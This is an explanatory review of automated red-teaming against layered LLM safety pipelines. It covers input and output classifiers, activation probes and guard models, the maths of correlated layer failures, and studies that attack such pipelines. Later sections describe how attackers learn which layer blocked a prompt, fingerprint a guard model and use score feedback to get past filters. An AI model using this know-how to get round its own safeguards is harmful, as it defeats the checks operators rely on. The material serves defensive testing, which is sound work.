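# Automated red-teaming of AI systems with several safety layers

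## What a layered AI system is and what it means to test one

Automated red-teaming is the use of software to search for inputs that make an AI system break its operator's rules. The systems discussed here contain a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer a written request, or prompt, with text of its own. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with making a chemical weapon. Users have repeatedly found that rewording a refused request can get an answer, and an input that does this is called a jailbreak. Developers have therefore added further checks around the model. Customers now often use a *pipeline*, which consists of a target model that writes the answers and safety *layers* in front of it, behind it and inside it. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation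 FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that such pipelines already guarded Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

Layered AI systems apply defence in depth, a principle that AI developers took from older safety-critical fields. No single safeguard is reliable, so a defender uses several and counts on one to catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an international expert review, compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a row of slices lets little through as long as the holes do not line up. Whether they line up in a given system has to be tested. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns that detectors built from language models may have failures that correlate with those of the models they monitor.

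### One request through the pipeline

If a user asks for instructions for making a nerve agent, the input classifier receives the request first. It is usually a language model smaller than the target, either fine-tuned for the task or given written instructions and examples, and it returns a score for how likely the text is to break the policy. A language model in this role is called a guard model. The target has not answered yet, so the classifier can judge only the prompt. It will probably block this plain request, but a request that hides its purpose is more likely to get through.

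The prompt then reaches the target model, which has its own layer of protection, refusal training. The developer has adjusted the model's parameters on examples until harmful requests tend to produce a refusal. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), counts this kind of fine-tuning among the most common defences, since it adds almost no overhead to each answer, although the developer has to repeat the work for every new model. Unlike a classifier, refusal training has no separate score or threshold, because a refusal is one of the texts that the model may produce.

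If the model answers, the output classifier checks the response before the user gets it. It can catch harm that the prompt concealed, because instructions for a weapon tend to be recognizable however the user asked for them. McKenzie and colleagues gave their output classifier the complete response, but many products show text as the model writes it so that users don't have to wait. The classifier then has to classify a partial response, and if it flags the text halfway through, the user has already read the first half.

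Designers disagree about whether the output classifier should also receive the prompt. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described one classifier for prompts and another that saw only responses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then scores the prompt and response together as the response is generated. They did this because some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question. McKenzie and colleagues argue against including the prompt, because it may contain text written by an attacker to fool the input classifier, and the same text might fool the output classifier too. Both arguments have merit, but Anthropic's own red-teaming favoured the exchange design.

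### Other kinds of layer

Xu and colleagues sort defences by where they act: before the model, in its instructions, in its training, during generation, or on the finished response. The three layers above act at three of these points. Several other kinds of layer appear in research and in products.

An activation probe is a small classifier that works on the target model's internal state. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In its simplest form the probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and squeezes the sum into a probability:

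$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's learned parameters, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues average the sum over a window of neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd token does not cause a whole conversation to be flagged. Probes cost little to run because the target model has to compute the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes for Google's models, estimates that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same classification. The best results there came from trusting the probe when its score was extreme and passing the doubtful cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model, though the error bars were wide. Only someone with access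 to the model's internals can add a probe, so a company that rents a model through an online interface can use only layers that act on text.

In a cascade, one layer passes doubtful cases to the next, which affects what the first layer's verdict means. In one version by Cunningham and colleagues, a light classifier read all traffic and sent about a tenth of it to a second classifier that used roughly three times as much compute. A flag from the light classifier led to a closer look rather than a refusal, so the designers could tolerate many false alarms.

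A likelihood filter uses a language model to screen out text that a person would seldom type. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the filter rejects text whose probabilities are very low throughout (text of high perplexity). Some automated attacks produce such text, and the filter catches them, but it does little against a jailbreak written in fluent prose.

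An operator can use a system prompt, a set of instructions placed ahead of the user's text, to tell the model to treat that text with care. This costs almost nothing, but it works only to the extent that the model follows the instructions. Perturb-and-vote wrappers (NIST cites SmoothLLM as an example) make several randomly altered copies of the prompt, run the model on each and aggregate the outputs. This assumes that a jailbreak depends more on its exact wording than an honest question does. The operator pays for several model runs per request, and the quality of the answers may suffer. Behind these layers, operators often monitor accounts, which does not stop the first harmful answer but can lead to a ban. For an automated attack that needs thousands of attempts, a ban may be the more serious obstacle.

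### The pipeline as a formula

McKenzie and colleagues describe a pipeline as a wrapper that turns one text-answering system into another. Let $q$ be the prompt and $m(q)$ the target model's response. The input classifier gives the prompt a score $f_{\text{in}}(q)$ between 0 and 1, the output classifier gives the response a score $f_{\text{out}}(m(q))$, and each has a threshold, $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$. The pipeline $P$ then behaves as follows:

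$$P(q)=\begin{cases} m(q) & \text{if } f_{\text{in}}(q)<t_{\text{in}} \text{ and } f_{\text{out}}(m(q))<t_{\text{out}}\\ \text{a blank or a standard refusal} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each additional classifier adds a condition, and the user gets the model's response only if every score stays below its threshold. Refusal training is not a separate condition because it is part of $m$. When the model refuses, both classifiers will normally let the refusal through, but the attacker still gains nothing.

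Success therefore needs its own definition. The attacker starts from a forbidden request $q_0$ and submits a rewritten prompt $q'$. A function $H(q_0, P(q'))$ rates how harmful the returned answer is as an answer to $q_0$. In practice a judge, usually another language model, supplies the rating. Xu and colleagues also rate the answer against the original request. This matters because an attack program that rewrites a question until no layer blocks it may end up with a harmless question, whose answer would pass every layer but be useless to the attacker.

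The formula also shows why several layers make the search harder than one. The prompt has to pass the input classifier yet keep enough of the original meaning for the target model to give a useful answer, and that answer must then pass the output classifier. Changes that help meet one condition often make another harder to meet. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. It means little without knowing how many attempts were allowed and how strict the judge was. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, gave one of their attacks 40 tries per request and counted it as successful if any try produced an answer with the judge's highest harm rating.

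Thresholds are partly a commercial decision. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more honest requests from people such as chemistry students and nurses. This problem, called over-refusal, limits how strict any layer can be. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a safeguard can look strong in adversarial testing and still be impractical if it turns away too much harmless traffic. Settings differ widely. McKenzie and colleagues allowed their experimental pipelines to refuse 15% of a set of benign queries, a rate they call impractically high for most applications, while the final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic. These figures come from different kinds of query, so they are not exactly comparable, but an ASR measured on a pipeline as strict as the first may well make the defence look stronger than it would be at a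 practical setting.

### Red-teaming, by people and by machine

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the word red-teaming to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which one side played the Soviet Union to anticipate its moves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, defines AI red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to find harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure, and *STAR* (2024) adopts this definition. Red-teaming differs from ordinary evaluation in that the tester is trying to make the system fail.

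At first people red-teamed AI systems by hand, and some still do. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with a public dataset of 38,961 attacks. In its tests, models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew, but size made no clear difference for the other types of model. Human testers are expensive, and they tend to try only the attacks that occur to them.

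In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write test cases. An attacker model writes a question, the target model answers it, and a classifier decides whether the answer is harmful. This loop needs no access to the internals of the target or the classifier. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and the harm tested was offensive language. Given a short general instruction, the attacker model produced half a million distinct questions. Only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, but that came to 18,444 failures.

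Perez and colleagues then used the failures to improve the attacker. They showed it earlier successes as examples, fine-tuned it on them, and finally trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, in this case offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate above 40%, but it also made the attacker repetitive. A single word occurred in 78% of its questions because it kept reusing one pattern that worked. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model preserved more variety but lowered the success rate somewhat. Testers who want to find a system's full range of weaknesses need variety, even though a real attacker may need only one weakness, and later methods have involved the same trade-off between variety and success rate.

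Perez and colleagues acknowledged that a biased attacker model leaves whole kinds of question untried and that a poor classifier overlooks failures, so they offered the method as a complement to human testing. Their target also had no separate filters around it. The scheme is still in use, and NIST describes current automated red-teaming as a combination of attacker model, target and judge in which the judge's verdicts can train the attacker and no person needs to revise the candidates.

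### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a forbidden answer from the system. A *universal* jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. Prompt injection targets AI agents, which are systems that read web pages, e-mails or documents and then take actions. An outsider plants instructions in that material for the agent to follow. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and notes that the harm often falls on the user, whose data an agent might send to a stranger. The distinction matters for defence because an input classifier that examines only what the user types will never receive an instruction hidden in a web page.

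Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and read the replies. Grey-box attackers fall in between. White-box tests show how a system would hold up against the best-informed attacker, and black-box tests are closer to the situation of an outsider who has only a user account. In a layered system, the attacker may also know one layer but not another, or be able to tell which layer produced a refusal.

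An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the defence, unlike a fixed list of known jailbreaks. NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box case because it assumes the attacker knows which protections are in place. A program can also adapt without that knowledge, by changing its next prompt based on how the pipeline handled the last one. NIST insists on adaptive testing because researchers in this field have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and stronger attackers have then broken them.

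### Why a test for a bare model can mislead

Most jailbreak research has studied target models alone. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) points out that real products often also have filters, and argues that an attack should count only if it passes both the input and output filters and still produces the harmful answer. By that standard, a high attack success rate (ASR) against a model without filters can overstate the danger of the product built around it.

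The opposite error, which is worse for a defender, is to conclude that a pipeline is secure because an attack that works on bare models fails against it. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues ask whether such a failure means that the defences are robust or only that the attack wasn't designed for several layers. One attack rephrased requests to persuade the target model but took no account of the classifiers. It had a 0% success rate against their best pipeline on a set of especially dangerous requests. An attack they built for layered systems reached 71% on the same pipeline and requests, so the first result, though accurate for that attack, would have been a poor estimate of the pipeline's security.

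However, the designers of that attack knew that the system had an input classifier and an output classifier, and could see which layer had stopped each attempt. They also used persuasion techniques that other researchers had documented. Xu and colleagues find that most jailbreak methods still rely heavily on human-designed strategies, which tend to produce prompts that vary little and are easier to detect. The alternative is generic search, in which a program starts with no tactics or description of the defences and can learn only from the target's replies.

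Anyone who tests or runs a layered system will want to know whether a search that uses no information about the layers can find prompts that get past all of them, and whether it needs strategies written by people to do so. If it needs them, a defender can collect the known strategies and train against them, and attackers will depend on people to invent new ones. If it does not, keeping the design of the defences secret offers less protection than it seems to, and much depends on how many queries an attacker can make.

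## How much protection several layers add

The usual argument for adding layers is multiplication. Suppose that one layer misses a fifth of attacks and another misses a tenth. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, only 2% of attacks get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule. If $m_i$ is the miss rate of layer $i$, and no layer's failures depend on another's, the share of attacks that get past all the layers is

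$$\prod_i m_i$$

On this reasoning, a few mediocre layers make a strong pipeline.

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) applies the argument to a proposed seven-layer design for government chatbots. In its example, an attacker who escalates gradually over a long conversation faces four of the layers. Patil puts the attacker's chance of getting past each one at 0.30 for a filter that judges the meaning of each message, 0.15 for a program that tracks the risk of the whole conversation, 0.20 for an anomaly detector, and 0.05 for human reviewers. The product is 0.00045, or 0.045%. All four inputs are estimates from the literature rather than measurements on a working system.

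Patil also explains why the product may be far too low. The filter, the risk tracker and the anomaly detector all depend on the meaning of the text, so an attack that passes for an ordinary conversation may get past all three. A sensitivity table raises the combined rate to 0.8% if the correlation between layers is low, 3.5% if it is moderate and 8.2% if it is high. The table is only a rough guide, because Patil's own formula gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3% for the same cases. The 8.2% figure is also impossible if the human reviewers miss only 5%, because an attack must get past the reviewers to get past all four layers.

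Patil then simulated four of the automated layers on 716 attack scenarios, and together they flagged 72.9%. Most of these detections came from the meaning filter, which flagged 43.6% of the scenarios when no other layer did. Each of the other three layers was the only one to flag about 1% of the scenarios or less. Most of the scenarios were single requests, so the layers that follow a conversation had little to analyze.

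### The effect of correlation

For two layers, the cost of shared failures has an exact formula. Let $b_1$ be 1 if an attack gets past the first layer and 0 if it does not, and let $b_2$ be the same for the second layer. Their averages are the miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The attack succeeds only when both are 1, so the ASR is the average of $b_1b_2$. The covariance of $b_1$ and $b_2$ is that average minus $p_1p_2$, and the correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$. Rearranging gives

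$$\text{ASR} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With $p_1 = 0.2$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the first term is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. The ASR is therefore 0.02 if the layers are independent ($\rho = 0$) and 0.08, four times as high, if $\rho = 0.5$. The better layer alone has an ASR of 0.10, so a seemingly moderate correlation removes three quarters of the benefit of adding the weaker layer.

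The correlation cannot take just any value. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives its ceiling, which for $p_2 \le p_1$ is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_2(1-p_1)}{p_1(1-p_2)}}$$

In the example this comes to about 0.67. At that correlation, every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the weaker one, and the ASR is 0.10. Two layers with very different miss rates can therefore have a low correlation even when the weaker one adds no protection.

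The formula covers only two layers. With three or more, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the layers fail at once, so testers have to measure that rate on the whole combination.

### Why separately built components fail together

Software engineers have studied this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions so that an error in one need not cause a failure. The benefit depends on the versions failing on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions fail independently. As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts, the versions failed together significantly more often than independence would predict, and a few types of fault accounted for most of the joint failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated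 Code* (2026) attributes such failures to developers interpreting an ambiguous specification the same way, using common design strategies and reasoning similarly.

Teams do not even need to share a mistake. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a separately written version fails on input $x$. Two such versions both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, and the average over all inputs is

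$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is never negative, so layers fail together at least as often as multiplying their miss rates would suggest, and more often whenever difficulty varies. Suppose a quarter of attacks are hard to detect, and two layers each independently miss 40% of these but both catch all the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks. Multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is 4%.

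*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* also cites later work by Les Hatton, who found that using several versions of a program may improve reliability in practice even when their failures are correlated. A second safety layer can likewise still add protection when its failures are correlated with the first layer's, but its miss rate alone is not enough to calculate how much.

Yang measured how far this applies to AI safeguards that screen agents' actions. The test set contained 560 actions that should be blocked, such as destructive commands. One layer was a set of 174 hand-written text patterns, and the others were chat models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. The pattern layer missed 13.4%. Combined with one of the same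 judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

To compare combinations, Yang converts a joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $g$ is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the pattern layer with one judge was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were equivalent to 1.26 independent layers.

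These results favour layers that work in different ways, but they do not show that simple patterns are good protection. The pattern layer missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-administration actions that the patterns did not target. On another team's set, where every layer missed most cases, the pattern layer's pairings with judges fell about midway between complete overlap and independence. Yang also added a package of cloud rules, which lowered the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The added rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed, so they did not make the combination any stronger.

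Nobody was attacking Yang's layers, however, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matches none of them. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied the theory of redundant components to computer security in 2004. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that the analogy with ordinary reliability is limited, because the theory assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution, even if it is unknown, whereas an attacker chooses the inputs and can target any weakness the layers share.

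### Three measurements that differ

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured shared failures among seven safety layers under attack in a study first released in August 2026. They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse.

A researcher can attack each layer separately and record which forbidden requests get answered. If two layers fail on the same requests, they are weak on the same subjects. But a different prompt got past each layer, and there may be no single prompt that gets past both.

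Testing both layers on the same prompts avoids this problem. It also provides the measurement needed for the two-layer formula, because every layer in a pipeline handles the same request. However, the prompts still come from searches against one layer at a time, and an attacker facing the whole pipeline would search for different ones.

Only a direct attack on the assembled pipeline measures what an attacker can achieve. This measurement matters most to the operator, but it does not show which layers share a weakness, and it may change if the operator reorders the layers.

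The study used all three measurements. Its layers were a likelihood filter, a filter for anomalous tokens, an eight-billion-parameter guard model, two activation probes (one on an early layer of the target's network and one on a middle layer), a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a perturb-and-vote wrapper. The targets were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two open-weight models from 2023. Llama-2 refuses far more readily than Vicuna. For each of 100 forbidden requests, a genetic search recombined and improved candidate prompts, ranking any prompt the layer admitted above any it blocked. The researchers ran everything three times with different random seeds, and an automated judge scored the answers.

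The experiment also included a control that earlier work had lacked, which was to repeat the search against a model with no added layers. A search that relies on chance succeeds on somewhat different requests each time, but it tends to succeed on the easy ones. Two undefended runs should therefore agree to some extent, and two layers share a weakness of their own only if their results agree more than that. On Vicuna, the correlations between yes-or-no outcomes ($\varphi$) for three pairs of undefended runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. The runs have to be independent. In an earlier version of the work, different layers shared the same random sequence, so some searches repeated one another and their agreement was not evidence of a shared weakness.

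### What the attacks on single layers found

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that no pair of layers is distinguishable from the control. Among the fifteen pairs without the guard model, correlations ran from 0.488 to 0.646, which would have suggested serious shared blind spots if there had been no control. Only five of these pairs were above 0.620, by at most 0.026, which is well within the scatter of the control runs. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110, because the guard blocked nearly everything and left little variation to correlate.

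This does not mean that the layers are independent, since a correlation near 0.62 is a long way from zero. Most of it seems to come from the requests. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a model in which each layer $d$ has its own strength $\alpha_d$ and each request $i$ has a difficulty $u_i$ that is the same for every layer:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{success}) = \alpha_d + u_i$$

The choice of request accounted for 69% of the variance in this statistical model. Controlling instead for how often the undefended target had answered each request reduced the average correlation among the fifteen pairs from 0.585 to 0.171. This is the pattern Eckhardt and Lee described. Here, the difficulty comes from the target model and the list of requests rather than from similarity between the layers.

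The layers also differed greatly in how much protection they added. The genetic search had an ASR of 0.74 against Vicuna alone. When the seven layers were tested one at a time, five left the ASR between 0.72 and 0.75. The perturb-and-vote wrapper lowered it to 0.65, and the guard model lowered it to 0.03. The automated judge was not perfectly consistent, but its errors were far too small to explain the drop to 0.03.

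The ranking changed under a second attack, in which an attacker model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. It used a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. It did worse than the genetic search against every layer except the guard model, where its ASR was 0.19. Across all the attempts against the guard, only the attacker model succeeded in 55 cases and only the genetic search in six. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the style of the prompts. The guard recognized the genetic search's prompts as attempted jailbreaks, while the attacker model reworded the request until it looked harmless.

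The guard cut the attack success rate from 0.74 to 0.03 under the genetic search, but only from 0.22 to 0.19 under the second attack. A defender who had tested with the genetic search alone would have thought the guard almost sufficient. The paper describes the guard as still useful because about 81% of the second attack's attempts failed against it. This seems generous, since that attack failed on 78% of requests without the guard.

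The likelihood filter's strength depends even more clearly on the attack. It blocked every prompt with a machine-generated suffix but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search.

### The same prompts for every layer

The researchers next gave every layer all 800 final prompts from the searches against Vicuna. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked any prompts. Each returned the target's own answers, so each also had a correlation of 1.000 with the undefended target. The formula for two layers gives the right result here, since both had an ASR of 0.735 and with $\rho = 1$ the pair's ASR is also 0.735.

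Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the undefended target on the same prompts in any such test. By that standard, four of the seven layers did almost nothing. The token-anomaly filter blocked seven prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 30, while the guard model blocked 786. This part of the study used only one replicate, so it gives no estimate of how much the figures would vary.

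A layer can block many prompts and still add little protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts (64%), but nearly all of them would have failed anyway. Outcomes with the probe had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model.

### Attacking the assembled pipeline

A company that has tested its layers separately can estimate the strength of the whole pipeline without another round of attacks by counting the requests on which every layer failed in its own test. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this composed estimate with direct attacks on six combinations of layers, using the genetic search. The results for Vicuna were as follows.

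| Layers in the pipeline | ASR composed from separate tests | ASR of the strongest layer alone | ASR when attacked as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Middle-layer and early-layer probes | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturb-and-vote | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
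| All layers except the guard model | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| All seven layers | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In the first five rows, the composed estimate is too low by more than chance would readily explain. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six layers without the guard lowered the ASR from 0.65 to 0.57, but the estimate from the separate tests was 0.47, so the layers achieved less than half of the expected reduction. Multiplying the six individual rates would have given about 0.14, but that product counts the target's own refusals six times.

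Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between layers, but randomness in the search may explain much of it, at least for the pairs. Two separate runs against the undefended model each succeeded on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. The formula then implies that both runs succeeded on about 67% of requests. The estimate therefore drops by seven percentage points even with no layer present, because a request leaves the count whenever either run happens to fail on it. The gaps for the four pairs are similar, between 6.7 and 8.7 points. Whatever the cause, separate tests make the pipeline look safer than it is.

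With all seven layers in place, the genetic search succeeded on 2.3% of requests, against 3.0% for the guard model alone, and the two rates were not statistically distinguishable. The other six layers may have added some protection, but the guard model provided nearly all of it. The guard model was much weaker against the attacker model, so the 2.3% does not show how well the pipeline resists attacks in general.

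### The cost in harmless requests

False alarms accumulate differently from misses. An attack must get past every layer, but a harmless request fails if even one layer rejects it. If layer $i$ wrongly blocks a fraction $f_i$ of harmless requests and the layers act independently, the pipeline blocks

$$1-\prod_i(1-f_i)$$

Using this formula, Patil estimated that the seven layers of *CivicShield* would refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries, which Patil considers unacceptable for a public service. In the simulation, four layers flagged 13.8% of legitimate queries. Patil reduced the share blocked to 2.9% by requiring further evidence before the pipeline refused a flagged query. Because of this rule, the pipeline blocked only 29.3% of attacks outright, although it flagged 72.9%.

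Correlation between layers reduces the number of harmless requests refused, because layers that reject the same requests block fewer in total than layers that reject different ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed found this overlap when they tested their layers separately on 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to the forbidden ones. Vicuna alone refused 8% of these prompts. In the layer tests, 60% were refused by at least one layer's setup, compared with the 81% expected if refusals had been independent.

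The assembled pipeline refused 83% of the prompts. It refused every prompt that any layer had refused when tested alone, plus 23 that no layer had refused. Interaction between the layers is a convincing explanation for the additional 23. The refusal prompt and the perturb-and-vote wrapper change what the target generates, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The probes also had to read the target's internal state after these changes. The pipeline refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in a separate set, chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly.

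The system was stricter than the researchers intended. They had adjusted the filters, probes and guard so that each would block about 1% of an ordinary collection of instructions, but the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts, which share much of their subject matter with forbidden requests. A threshold that rarely blocks everyday traffic may therefore block many harmless requests from people who work on sensitive subjects.

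### How far the results carry

Results on the second target, Llama-2, support some of these findings and leave others open. With no added layers, the genetic search had an ASR of only 0.15. The three control runs varied so much (0.504, 0.237 and 0.171) that the researchers could not compare the pairs of layers. After two replicates, the control was at 0.504 and no pair was above it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result, but the third replicate removed that support.

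The comparison for the assembled pipeline did hold up. Without the guard, attacks on the six layers had a success rate of 0.063, compared with the 0.013 predicted from the separate tests. The rate with the refusal prompt alone was 0.053, so the other five layers brought no measurable improvement. With the guard included, none of 300 attempts succeeded, but the pipeline also refused all 500 harmless prompts, so this result doesn't show that it can block attacks and remain usable. Even without any layers, Llama-2 had refused half of the 100 counterparts.

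Both targets are small and old compared with current products. Unlike a well-trained commercial model, the weaker one answered most forbidden requests under attack, which made the layers easy to compare. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their results do not establish the same pattern for frontier models, proprietary pipelines, conversations of several turns or prompt injection. They tried two attacks, and neither could switch between strategies as a determined person would. The exact figures should not be applied to a modern system. The difference between testing layers separately and testing the whole system is more likely to carry over, since it appeared on both targets and follows partly from the arithmetic.

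The method also works least well on the best safeguards. If a layer blocks everything an attack produces, it has no failures to correlate with another layer's. The layer may be strong, or the search may not have been suited to it, as with the guard model before the second attack.

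## What an attacker can learn by querying an unknown system

An attack program improves its prompts by comparing the replies they get. If every prompt gets the same refusal, the program has nothing to compare and can only guess. The speed of an attack therefore depends on how much information the pipeline reveals in each reply, and the operator can partly control that amount.

### Access to the layers

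McKenzie and colleagues classify attackers by two kinds of access. Separability is how well an attacker can query the layers one at a time or tell their verdicts apart. Opacity is how much of a layer's workings stays hidden from the attacker.

An attacker with *separable* access can run each layer alone on any text. Literal separable access is unrealistic, because someone who could run the target model without its filters would not need to get past them. However, parts of a pipeline are often available elsewhere. For example, OpenAI offers a moderation classifier as a separate service. An attacker may also have full control of a similar pipeline. With *semi-separable* access, the attacker must send every prompt through the whole pipeline but can tell which layer stopped it. With *inseparable* access, the attacker learns only whether the system gave an answer.

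A black-box classifier returns only a yes or no. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute the classifier's scores and gradients. The gradients estimate how each change to the text would move the score. Some services return a score but keep the weights private. The table shows what an attacker learns from one query in each case.

| Access to the layers | Yes or no only | Scores | Weights |
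|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | Whether that layer admits the text | How far the text is from that layer's threshold | The score, and which changes would probably lower it |
| Semi-separable | Which layer stopped the prompt, and that every earlier layer admitted it | How close the prompt came to the threshold at each layer it reached | The same as above, because anyone with the weights can run the layer alone |
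| Inseparable | Whether all the layers admitted the prompt | How close the prompt came overall, if the system returns a combined score | The same as above, if the attacker knows which model the layer uses |

McKenzie and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 and found that both were semi-separable. The form and timing of a block showed whether it came from the input classifier, the target model or a later check. An attacker has to work through the layers of such a system from front to back, because a block at the input classifier hides what the later layers would have done. The attacker can test the output classifier only on text that the target model will write.

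An attacker's access can improve during an attack. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed that black-box queries can reveal which guard model a system uses. In tests on four open-source guard models, the method identified the right one every time in several scenarios. An attacker who recognizes an open-source guard can download it to get its weights as well as its verdicts.

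### How much one answer is worth

Information theory measures the content of a reply in bits. If a pipeline admits a share $p$ of an attacker's prompts, a yes-or-no reply carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when the pipeline admits half the prompts. If it admits one in a thousand, the average reply carries about 0.011 bits, and if it admits none, the replies carry no information at all. A pipeline with three distinguishable layers has four possible outcomes (a block at any of the three, or an answer), so a reply can carry up to two bits. Concealing which layer acted brings the limit back to one.

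McKenzie and colleagues encountered the zero-information case with Claude Opus 4. When their automated search started from scratch, the input classifier blocked every attempt. The search made progress only after people had found a partial weakness by hand, which it then found a way to exploit reliably.

Even when some prompts get through, a yes-or-no reply is a poor measure of small improvements. Suppose that one version of an attack gets past a classifier on 10% of requests and a revised version on 12%. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the attacker needs about

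$$n \approx \frac{4\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

queries for each version, which comes to roughly 2,000. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the figure is about 12,000, although the revised version is twice as good. A search that makes thousands of small changes cannot afford this for every one of them.

An attacker who can see a classifier's scores needs far fewer queries. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, rewording a request lowered the input classifier's score from 1.0000 to 0.9998. Both versions were blocked because the threshold was about 0.05. The scores from these two queries are enough to tell an attacker that the rewording helped slightly, which the verdicts alone would not show.

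The text of a reply can also be useful, even if it is a refusal or an incomplete answer. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a judge on the attacker's side rate replies on several dimensions and used the ratings to choose what to change next. The attack succeeded 89.8% of the time on average across ten combinations of open-source model and dataset, with only 10 queries to the target per request. These targets were probably much easier to attack than a hardened commercial pipeline, so the richer feedback only partly explains the low query count. The judge also needs text to rate, so the attacker gets no such feedback from a pipeline that returns a blank.

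### What the attacker knows beforehand

Prior knowledge can make up for weak feedback. An attacker who knows that a pipeline contains a likelihood filter can require every candidate prompt to read fluently, instead of using queries to discover that odd text fails. The staged attack by McKenzie and colleagues also relies on this kind of knowledge. However, an attack written for a particular defence may be of little use once the operator replaces that defence.

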